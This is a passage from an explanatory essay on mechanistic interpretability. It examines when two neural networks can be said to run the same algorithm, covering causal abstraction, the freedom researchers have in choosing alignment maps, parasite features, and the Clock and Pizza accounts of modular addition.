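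Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take bubble sort through such a series, starting from the full algorithm, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They first drop the individual comparisons, leaving only the state of the list after each pass. Then they merge all the passes, and finally they keep only the sorted list. The last model fits any correct sorting procedure, including mergesort and insertion sort, so the fact that two systems both fit it is no evidence that they use the same procedure.

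The grain argument succeeds in a particular case only if some model between these two ends abstracts both circuits. Researchers can test any model they propose, but showing that no shared model exists is harder, because they can test only the algorithms that somebody has thought of.

Sameness in this sense is transitive as long as the high-level model and the admissible maps stay fixed. The chains that troubled Blass and colleagues can still arise if the model changes from one comparison to the next. For example, networks 1 and 2 may share one algorithm and networks 2 and 3 another, while networks 1 and 3 share neither.

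Trained networks can also fit a coarse model but differ at a finer level of detail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. BERT had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". A simple algorithm for this task checks whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second, and reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. The search found a perfect alignment with this algorithm in the ninth layer, where one set of coordinates appeared to record whether the first word implies the second.

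They then tried to split this set into one part for each word, with almost perfect scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The coordinates held the identities of the two words, which are enough to work out the relation between them. When they tried to extract the identity of the first object from the coordinates for "the first pair matches" in the equality network, the score was only 0.50 to 0.51. That network had already compared the pair and kept only the result. If another language model had already compared the two words by its ninth layer, it could fit the same coarse algorithm as BERT, but only BERT would fit a finer algorithm with a variable for each word.

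The test can also show that a network doesn't implement a proposed algorithm. Swapping the second and third inputs of the difference network makes it compare the first object with the third and the second with the fourth. This crossed network still gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, because with only 0s and 1s the answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) produce identical activations in every neuron after the input, although the first pair matches in one case and differs in the other. Copying these activations from either run into a third must therefore have the same effect, whereas copying B₁ in the algorithm would give opposite answers. So no group of these neurons, or rotation of them, can correspond to B₁.

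The failure also predicts that the crossed network will make a mistake on a new input. If we introduce a third kind of object, 2, and present (0, 1, 0, 2), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes". The difference network gets this right and the crossed network gets it wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that such predictions about new cases are a large part of what people want from an algorithmic explanation.

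The algorithm can still be made to fit the crossed network by letting the alignment map pair A₂ with the third input and A₃ with the second. Every intervention on B₁ and B₂ then has the predicted effect. A researcher may accept this map when testing whether the network compares two inputs at a time, but has to rule it out when testing whether the network compares the objects within each pair, because the task determines which objects form a pair.

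## How loose a description can be before every network matches

A researcher can make the equality algorithm fit the crossed network by pairing A₂ with the third input. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised an extreme version of this problem. They argued that almost any physical object runs almost any program if we may match the object's states to the program's states however we like. Searle's example was a wall, which by this standard runs the word processor WordStar.

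Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, while a rock warms from 20.1 to 20.2 to 20.3 degrees. If we count both 20.1 and 20.3 as A, and 20.2 as B, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. This labeling works for a program of any length, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same physical state.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this matching leaves out causal structure. It covers only what the rock happened to do, whereas a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. A program's state usually has several parts, and Chalmers required each part to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with the same causal relations among the physical parts as among the program's. The rock has only one temperature, so it can't match a program that stores two numbers and changes one according to the other.

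Causal abstraction is a more precise version of Chalmers's requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that people presumed such requirements would prevent the problem, but it has returned in a stronger form for neural networks.

### Some level always matches

Most of the disagreement so far has been about which level of description to use. Sun and Toneva prove that "same algorithm" means no more than "same outputs" if we try to avoid this disagreement by requiring only that two networks match at at least one level.

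Two networks that give the same output for every input in some set match when each is described by a causal model whose only variable besides the input is the output. The mechanism for that variable is "return whatever the network returns". The alignment map keeps the network's input and output and drops everything in between, so the only interventions left to check are those that set the input or the output, and these have the right effects automatically. Since the networks' outputs are the same, their models are identical, whatever happens inside the networks. Conversely, a model that abstracts both networks has to reproduce the outputs of both, so networks with different outputs can't share one.

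For addition modulo 59, the one-variable model fits the Clock and the Pizza, and it would also fit a network that had memorized every sum.

Sun and Toneva also show that two circuits aren't necessarily the same algorithm just because some more detailed network implements both. They build a network that runs both circuits in parallel and averages their outputs. The two outputs are always equal, so the combined network behaves exactly like each original. Each circuit is an abstraction of the combined network, because we can ignore the other half.

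In this construction, an intervention on one network can fail to change the final answer. Suppose we run the difference network and the match network side by side on (1, 1, 0, 1), where both output 0.01, meaning "no". Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source (1, 0, 0, 1) into the difference network changes its output to 0, meaning "yes". But the match network still outputs 0.01, so the average is 0.005, which still means "no". The proof avoids this problem by counting only interventions on the input and the final output, which is a much weaker test than the usual one. The result also holds without this restriction if we match each circuit's output to the output of its own half, before the averaging, because every intervention on that half then has the predicted effect.

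The last part of the theorem covers circuits with at least one variable that has no effect on the output. A single real number can encode a list of real numbers, for instance by interleaving their digits. The unused variable in one circuit can therefore hold the complete internal state of the other. Sun and Toneva use this to construct a one-to-one translation between any two such circuits with the same outputs. They conclude that a useful definition must limit which alignment maps it allows.

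### Alignment maps without limits

Storing one circuit inside a spare variable of another takes an absurdly complicated translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that translations of this kind can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm for its task, even when we choose the algorithm in advance and require it to predict the effects of swapping activations between runs. They assume that:

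1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so the pattern identifies the input. The alignment map can then look up the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates record everything else. When a researcher swaps in a value from another run, the map looks up the output that the algorithm predicts and converts the new combination of coordinates into activations that produce that output. The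 third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation itself, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

The difference, match and crossed networks all break the second assumption, because each produces identical activations for some pairs of inputs. The crossed network could fail the test only because its activations had lost the information about whether the first pair matched. Transformers usually lose much less information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding.

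The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, and a search for it might fail. To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers repeated the experiments on hierarchical equality with three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they were. The second was linear, like the rotations in the original experiments. The third was a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations as well as rotate it.

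The linear map reproduced the original pattern, in which the algorithm that compares both pairs fits the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With the non-linear map, the fit was close to perfect in every layer. The pattern therefore appears only with the weaker maps, although it had looked like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons.

They also tested untrained networks, whose weights were random. In the earlier work, a search over rotations did no better than chance on untrained networks with small layers. The most complex non-linear map scored over 80% on an untrained network with layers of only 16 neurons.

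The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on indirect object identification. In this task, two people appear in a text, say Juana and Kristi, and Kristi later gives something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to pick the answer.

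Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable weights) learned the task, but the algorithm aligned with models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million. When the weights were random, the alignment was perfect at every size. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

One algorithm, which stores the first object, failed to match the equality network even with the non-linear map. Its score stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Further experiments suggested that the network retained the object's identity but the map was too small to use it. A bigger map might well have succeeded, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't always help a researcher with limited computing power.

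The "dilemma" in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while those who allow any map learn nothing from a good fit. It is uncertain how often linear maps miss such variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode a symbol's position in the magnitude of the activations and its identity in their direction, so no linear map can separate the two. But they knew of no pretrained language model that computes with a non-linearly encoded variable.

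### Many algorithms in one small network

Researchers can find several algorithms in one network even with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions, so that they could list the possible explanations instead of searching for a good one. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

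The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

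They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each would pass every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different ways.

These totals somewhat overstate the problem for comparing algorithms, because the team counted two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference matters for locating an algorithm but not for identifying it. But two different algorithms also achieved perfect scores, so passing the test with one algorithm doesn't rule out another.

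The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the algorithm method. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions.

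Exhaustive counts are impossible for large networks, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Their XOR networks may still exaggerate the problem, because XOR has only four input combinations on which an algorithm could fail.

### Parasite features

An alignment can also pass the test by joining two unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with English grammar. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender makes no difference to the verb.

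Suppose one direction in the model's activations controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". We add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but connect its output to nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Let the verb direction have the value −0.5 for a sentence about one man or one woman.

Now suppose the alignment map replaces these two values with their sum and their difference (gender minus verb), which is a 45-degree rotation apart from the scale. For the man, the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5. For the woman, the sum is 0.5. If we copy her sum into his run and keep his difference, converting back gives 0 for gender and 0.5 for the verb direction, so the model now writes "are". Copying the sum from a sentence about another man changes nothing. The model therefore appears to use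 gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

The paper calls the resulting variable a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, and the alignment map supplies the missing connection between them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite feature if the gap between the two groups is large enough relative to the spread within each group and the distance the map has to push the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

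They then found parasite features in real models without adding any neurons. In Pythia-1b, a search over slightly extended rotations found one that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Without this intervention, the model writes "is" after "the woman", so nobody would mistake the result for a discovery about the model. The result on an addition task is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers.

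The algorithm adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones, adding the tens and carrying a 1 when the ones come to more than 9. If the model Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone weren't enough to find such a variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then allowed the map to rotate the activations and apply a further linear transformation to just two of the rotated coordinates. With this small extension, the swaps worked well, including on problems that the search hadn't used.

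To find out what the map had captured, the researchers moved the model's activations to points across this two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. One diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, while moving along the other changed the answer by 10. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which an adding algorithm has no use for. By contrast, in a genuine case, where the grammatical number of the subject controls the verb, the two directions lined up.

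They also removed both dimensions from the model's activations. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. A model that relied on this variable to carry should have made far more mistakes. The evidence isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also still have a carry variable in some other form.

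### Testing the proposed limits

Geiger, Harding and Icard's system M\*, which has variables D₁ and D₂, is a useful case for testing limits on alignment maps. Suppose we build it as a device. One component checks whether the first pair of inputs matches and stores the result in D₁. Another looks up all four inputs in a 16-row table and stores the final answer in D₂. The output copies D₂.

No component of this device checks whether the second pair matches. The device checks the first pair in D₁ but doesn't use the result, since changing D₁ never changes the output. Yet the translation recovers both variables of the equality algorithm, with D₁ serving as B₁.

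| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? (B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differs | matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A good limit should exclude M\*, along with the lookup maps and parasite features, without excluding the equality network that needed only a rotation.

The most common limit is to allow only **linear maps**. This excludes M\*, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂, even with a constant added, is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. It also excludes the lookup maps. One reason for this limit is that the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily read a linearly encoded variable. But the limit still allows parasite features and the many explanations of the XOR network, which used the neurons as they were. It may also exclude genuine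 variables, like the symbol positions in the networks that repeat sequences.

**Simplicity** seems a natural requirement when complicated maps cause the trouble, but it is hard to decide how simple a map must be. The translation of M\* involves a single comparison, so it is far simpler than many maps that researchers would want to keep. In the XOR experiments, several explanations remained even after simple or sparse ones were preferred, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. They worried that a powerful probe might learn to compute the variable itself rather than find it in the activations, and they never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

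The complexity of a map is still informative if we measure it instead of limiting it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. The linear map's fit improved roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once training was complete. A simple map that fits the trained model but not an untrained one is therefore some evidence that training produced the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are tempted to favour linear maps for this reason, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

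Some philosophers would require the network's states to have real **representational content**. On this view, a network implements the equality algorithm only if some state in it means "the second pair matches". Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss three conditions for a state to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The second condition looks promising because the added gender neuron carries information that the model never uses, and removing the supposed carry variable hardly affected addition.

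Whether M\* meets the condition depends on what we count as use. Changing D₁ alone has no effect, which suggests that the system doesn't use it. But setting B₁ also involves rewriting D₂'s mechanism, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that M\* can meet the condition if we allow such operations. Appealing to content also risks circularity, because on many accounts an internal state gets its content from its causal role, and we need to know which algorithm the system implements to identify that role. Content can then help us choose between algorithms only if we can determine it independently.

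Geiger and colleagues prefer to look at prediction on new inputs. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the algorithm fit, since the translation in principle lets a researcher control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know how it will handle other cases or what it will do after more training.

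They imagine a child who has learned the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares the objects within each pair and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to handle a pair of arrows too. M\* doesn't support this prediction because its table has no rows for arrows.

This test works well against lookup maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear map, the alignment generalized to new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences whose names hadn't appeared in the search. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as a price in a different currency.

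New inputs don't expose every parasite feature. The gender algorithm wrongly predicts "are" whenever the subject is a woman, so ordinary sentences can refute it. But the carry algorithm gives the correct sum for every problem, and the swaps kept working on problems that weren't used in the search. The evidence against that alignment came from removing the variable and from mapping the space around it. Researchers should also test predictions about new interventions, especially ones the search didn't optimize.

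No single limit handles every case, but some combinations do fairly well. One combination requires a map to be linear, to fit the trained network but not an untrained one, to keep working on unfamiliar inputs, and to find a variable whose removal damages the behaviour. This would exclude M\*, the lookup maps and, as far as the evidence goes, the parasite features. It might still leave several algorithms for one network, and it would miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly.

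### What a claim of sameness has to specify

None of these limits excludes the one-variable model. Its alignment map is the simplest possible, and its predictions are never wrong for a network whose outputs it matches. We can exclude it only by choosing a level, which means requiring the shared model to contain certain internal variables. But that isn't enough, because with an unrestricted map we can find those variables in almost any network that solves the task. Anyone who claims that two circuits are the same algorithm therefore has to specify both the level and which maps are allowed.

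Without them, the claim has almost no content. Zerilli worried that the constant-grain rule virtually guaranteed a match between mind and brain, and in this case the match can be proved.

Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and we allow only one alignment map, exactly one set of weights implements it. If the interpretation is the one-variable model and we allow every map, every circuit with the right outputs implements it. An informative comparison has to be somewhere between these extremes, and moving towards the second always makes it easier for two networks to match.

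For example, the claim that the difference and match networks share the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ could have been false, since the same kind of map fails on the crossed network unless it is also allowed to rearrange the inputs. If a researcher loosens the map after a network fails, a later success is much weaker evidence, so it is better to decide before the search which maps to allow.

Someone who claims that two networks run different algorithms has to specify the same things. A search over rotations might find the algorithm in one network but miss it in the other only because the second encodes the same variable along a curve.

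## Modular addition: are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

The most closely studied claim that two networks run different algorithms concerns addition modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues wrote down both procedures in full, including a formula for every logit, so other researchers could check them. Both procedures treat whole numbers as points on a circle, but they combine two points differently.

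### The Clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered the first procedure in a one-layer transformer in 2023. Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock because it adds numbers the way people add hours. On a 12-hour dial, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

A network has to do this with coordinates. It places each number a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers go around the dial before they return to 0. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1. The network then calculates the coordinates of the sum:

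cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it compares this point with the point for each possible answer c, which gives c the logit

cos(w(a + b − c))

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the last step as winding the dial back by c. The right answer brings the dial back to zero, where the cosine is at its maximum of 1. For 10 + 3, the answer 1 therefore scores 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

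Both identities multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values from one token by a weight that can depend on another token.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight, so it couldn't multiply in this way. They call this network Model A, and a similar one with ordinary attention Model B. According to their analysis, Model A starts with the same points on a circle but averages them. The midpoint of a and b is

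cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the difference between the two numbers determines where on the line the midpoint lies. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at 120°, and the midpoint of 0 and 8 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 300°. Doubling either angle gives 240°, the position of 8. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza.

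The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs. Two ReLU neurons with opposite signs add up to an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The logit for c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The factor is 0 for two numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so the Pizza gives all 12 answers a logit of 0 and can't pick out the correct answer, 8.

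| Pair with the sum 8 | Clock's logit for 8 | Pizza's logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are nearly opposite. Model A compensates by using three circles with different frequencies, 17, 3 and 15. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the first circle, but it is 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the correct answer can still score highest.

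Copying an intermediate value from one run into another would distinguish the two formulas. In the Clock, the point for the sum is the same for 3 + 5 and 4 + 4, so copying it changes nothing. Copying the Pizza's midpoint from 3 + 5 into 4 + 4 leaves 8 as the answer but lowers its logit from 1 to 0.87. The two procedures therefore share a causal model that has a variable for the sum and predicts only the answer, as long as no pair of inputs is exactly opposite on every circle. They don't share one that also predicts the logits.

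### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues measured how closely Models A and B matched these descriptions. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a logit of slightly changing the first number's embedding with the effect of slightly changing the second's. It is 100% if the two effects always point in the same direction, as they must in a network that adds the embeddings before doing anything else. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other input, so the two effects usually point in different directions.

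Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit. Zhong and colleagues treat values below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock.

| | Model A (fixed attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
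| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also kept only one circle at a time in Model A's embeddings and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

To test what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention at many settings between fixed and ordinary. Networks nearer to fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those nearer to ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed a setting closer to ordinary attention to switch to the Clock. But architecture alone doesn't determine the procedure. After several attempts, the team trained a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention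 that scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance and 99.5% on gradient symmetricity, which makes it a Pizza. They also suggest that some networks are hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Zhong and colleagues proved that any symmetric combination of the two inputs' sines and cosines contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Because many circuits could produce that factor, they defined the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than its circuit. This definition is easy to apply, but a network may follow most of the Pizza's steps and still produce different logits.

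### Pizza circuits with Clock-like logits

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found such a network. It had fixed attention and carried out the Pizza's steps, but the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit.)

Their explanation starts from the fact that ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute value, the Pizza formula fitted better, by 0.99 to 0.85. The rest of the difference came from a weaker signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency. This signal adds a term to the logit proportional to

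−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

The term raises the correct logit most when the inputs are opposite, where the Pizza is weakest, and lowers it when they are equal. If its weight is 0.4, for example, the correct logit is 0.4 for an opposite pair and 0.6 for an equal pair, instead of 0 and 1. The correct logit therefore depends much less on the difference between the inputs, as in the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues had seen the same thing in Model A, which had three extra circles at double the main frequencies. They called these "accompanying pizzas" and concluded that they mattered little by the end of training, since Model A was still 99.7% accurate without them. Zhong's team trained with much stronger pressure towards small weights, which may be why the extra signal mattered more in Yip's networks. But isolating one circle also removes its accompanying pizza, so the 99% fit describes a network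 without the part that could make its logits look like the Clock's.

Yip and colleagues also worked out how the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most to midpoints at one angle, φ, and most raises the score of the answer at 2φ. Adding up the contributions of many neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and the total is close to cos(w(a + b − c)). In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. In 78 of those 100, the doubling rule fitted closely at every main frequency.

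### One template for both

Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues kept the distinction between Clock and Pizza circuits in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, but argued that, at a coarser level of description, both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us do arithmetic with a large modulus by using smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 each time. The numbers on the dial that leave 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave 1 after division by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both sets, so it is the answer. Sets like these, evenly spaced around the dial, are called cosets.

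A neuron can pick out a coset if its response rises and falls as a wave. At frequency 4 on a 12-hour dial, each step turns the position by 120°, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 all land on the same point and get the same response. This doesn't work for a 59-hour dial, because 59 is prime. But at frequency 15, four steps turn the position by 366°, just over a full turn. A neuron that responds most strongly to 20 responds to 16 and 24 with 99% of that strength, and to 12 and 28 with 98%, but hardly at all to 21. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset.

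In their template, a network uses a few random frequencies, and neurons at each frequency raise the scores of outputs in approximate cosets that contain the right answer. The network adds these scores across frequencies. With perfect scoring at Model A's three frequencies, the right answer would total 3, and no wrong answer would total more than 1.94.

McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. For one choice of margin, more than ln n random frequencies give the right answer a clear lead with a probability of at least one half. This threshold is about 4 for a modulus of 59 and 8.5 for 4,999. Their derivation uses several approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically, for moduli up to 4,013 in transformers and 4,999 in simpler networks without attention.

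They also tested whether neurons behave like waves. In networks without attention, with up to four layers, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of waves and keep 100% accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The first layer of the transformers fitted equally well, but later layers needed a second kind of term, which depends directly on the sum of the two inputs, as in the Clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic signals in a network that produces its answer as an image, so the pattern isn't limited to the architectures they studied.

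### Does the template exclude anything?

The part about approximate cosets excludes very little. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies the theorem, so the factual claim is that the neurons are wave-shaped. The definition also sets no useful limit on the size of an approximate coset, which can grow until it includes every number.

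That claim could have been false. A network would not need waves if it memorized all 3,481 sums, or if it added the numbers and subtracted 59 when the total was 59 or more. The limit on frequencies also excludes some networks that exist. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces this number, but they don't know why. So the template describes a large family of networks, but not every network that solves the task.

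McCracken and colleagues' template is less informative about how a network combines its inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of a whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues use it for what happens on a single circle, so they can both be right. McCracken and colleagues place their template at Marr's computational level, although they call it an algorithm. But the template specifies more than the function the networks compute, since memorization and ordinary addition compute the same function without following the template.

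The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem also has mixed support. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, which the paper counts as strong evidence. But across 100,000 networks trained with a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13, such frequencies were no more common than others. The second result fits the description "approximate" better than it fits the comparison with the theorem.

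A stricter version of the template would have one variable for each frequency, holding the sum's position on that frequency's circle. Researchers could then copy one circle's activations from another run and check whether only that circle's contribution to the output changes. The fits to waves show that the description is accurate in normal runs, but they don't test this prediction.

### Discs and doughnuts

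In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025), several of the same researchers argue instead that Zhong and colleagues were wrong about Model B and that the Clock as described doesn't arise in practice.

They studied all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency as a group. Before the ReLU, each neuron's activation is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). The phases φ and φ′ determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. If the two phases are equal, the activation becomes

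(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

The inputs now appear only in the two brackets, which are the coordinates of the midpoint multiplied by 2. The group's activations therefore form a flat disc, as in the Pizza, however many neurons the group has. If the phases are unrelated, the group preserves all four coordinates of the two inputs, and its activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circular direction for each input. Neither case gives the Clock's single circle, on which input pairs with the same sum share a point.

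The team downloaded Models A and B and looked for the directions in which the activations of such a group varied most. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the activations formed a disc. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side (concatenated) instead of added, the activations formed a torus, with the variance spread about equally over four directions.

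They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most. The table shows the distance between the designs' distributions on this measure and on Zhong's two measures. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and the maximum is about 1.4.

| Designs compared | Neurons' preferred inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
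|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Fixed attention and no attention, inputs added | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Fixed attention and no attention, inputs concatenated | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary attention and no attention, inputs concatenated | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The two attention designs are very close in their neurons' preferred inputs, though the difference is statistically significant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that these designs are very close on every measure, but the distance between them in gradient symmetricity is 0.78, which they label a very strong difference in their own table. But fixed attention is even further from plain addition on that measure, and Zhong and colleagues would expect both of those designs to be Pizzas. So a large gap in gradient symmetricity doesn't show that two designs run different algorithms.

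Some Clock-like activity also remains. A few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum, which the paper attributes to attention acting as a weak non-linear layer. In deeper networks, the activations often form a circle in later layers. A network can therefore represent the angle of the sum, but it usually computes that angle from a disc, with the help of ReLU neurons.

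The 99% also calls for caution because a share of variance measures how much of the activity a disc describes, which may differ from how much the network relies on the disc. Model B's correct logits depended far less on the difference between the inputs than Model A's did, so Model B must cancel or leave unused most of the variation along each line of the disc. Yip and colleagues' doubled frequencies show one way this could happen, though they studied only fixed attention.

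Zhong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, and not all later work has adopted the new account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), for example, still describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, citing both Nanda's and Zhong's papers.

### Are the disc and the torus the same?

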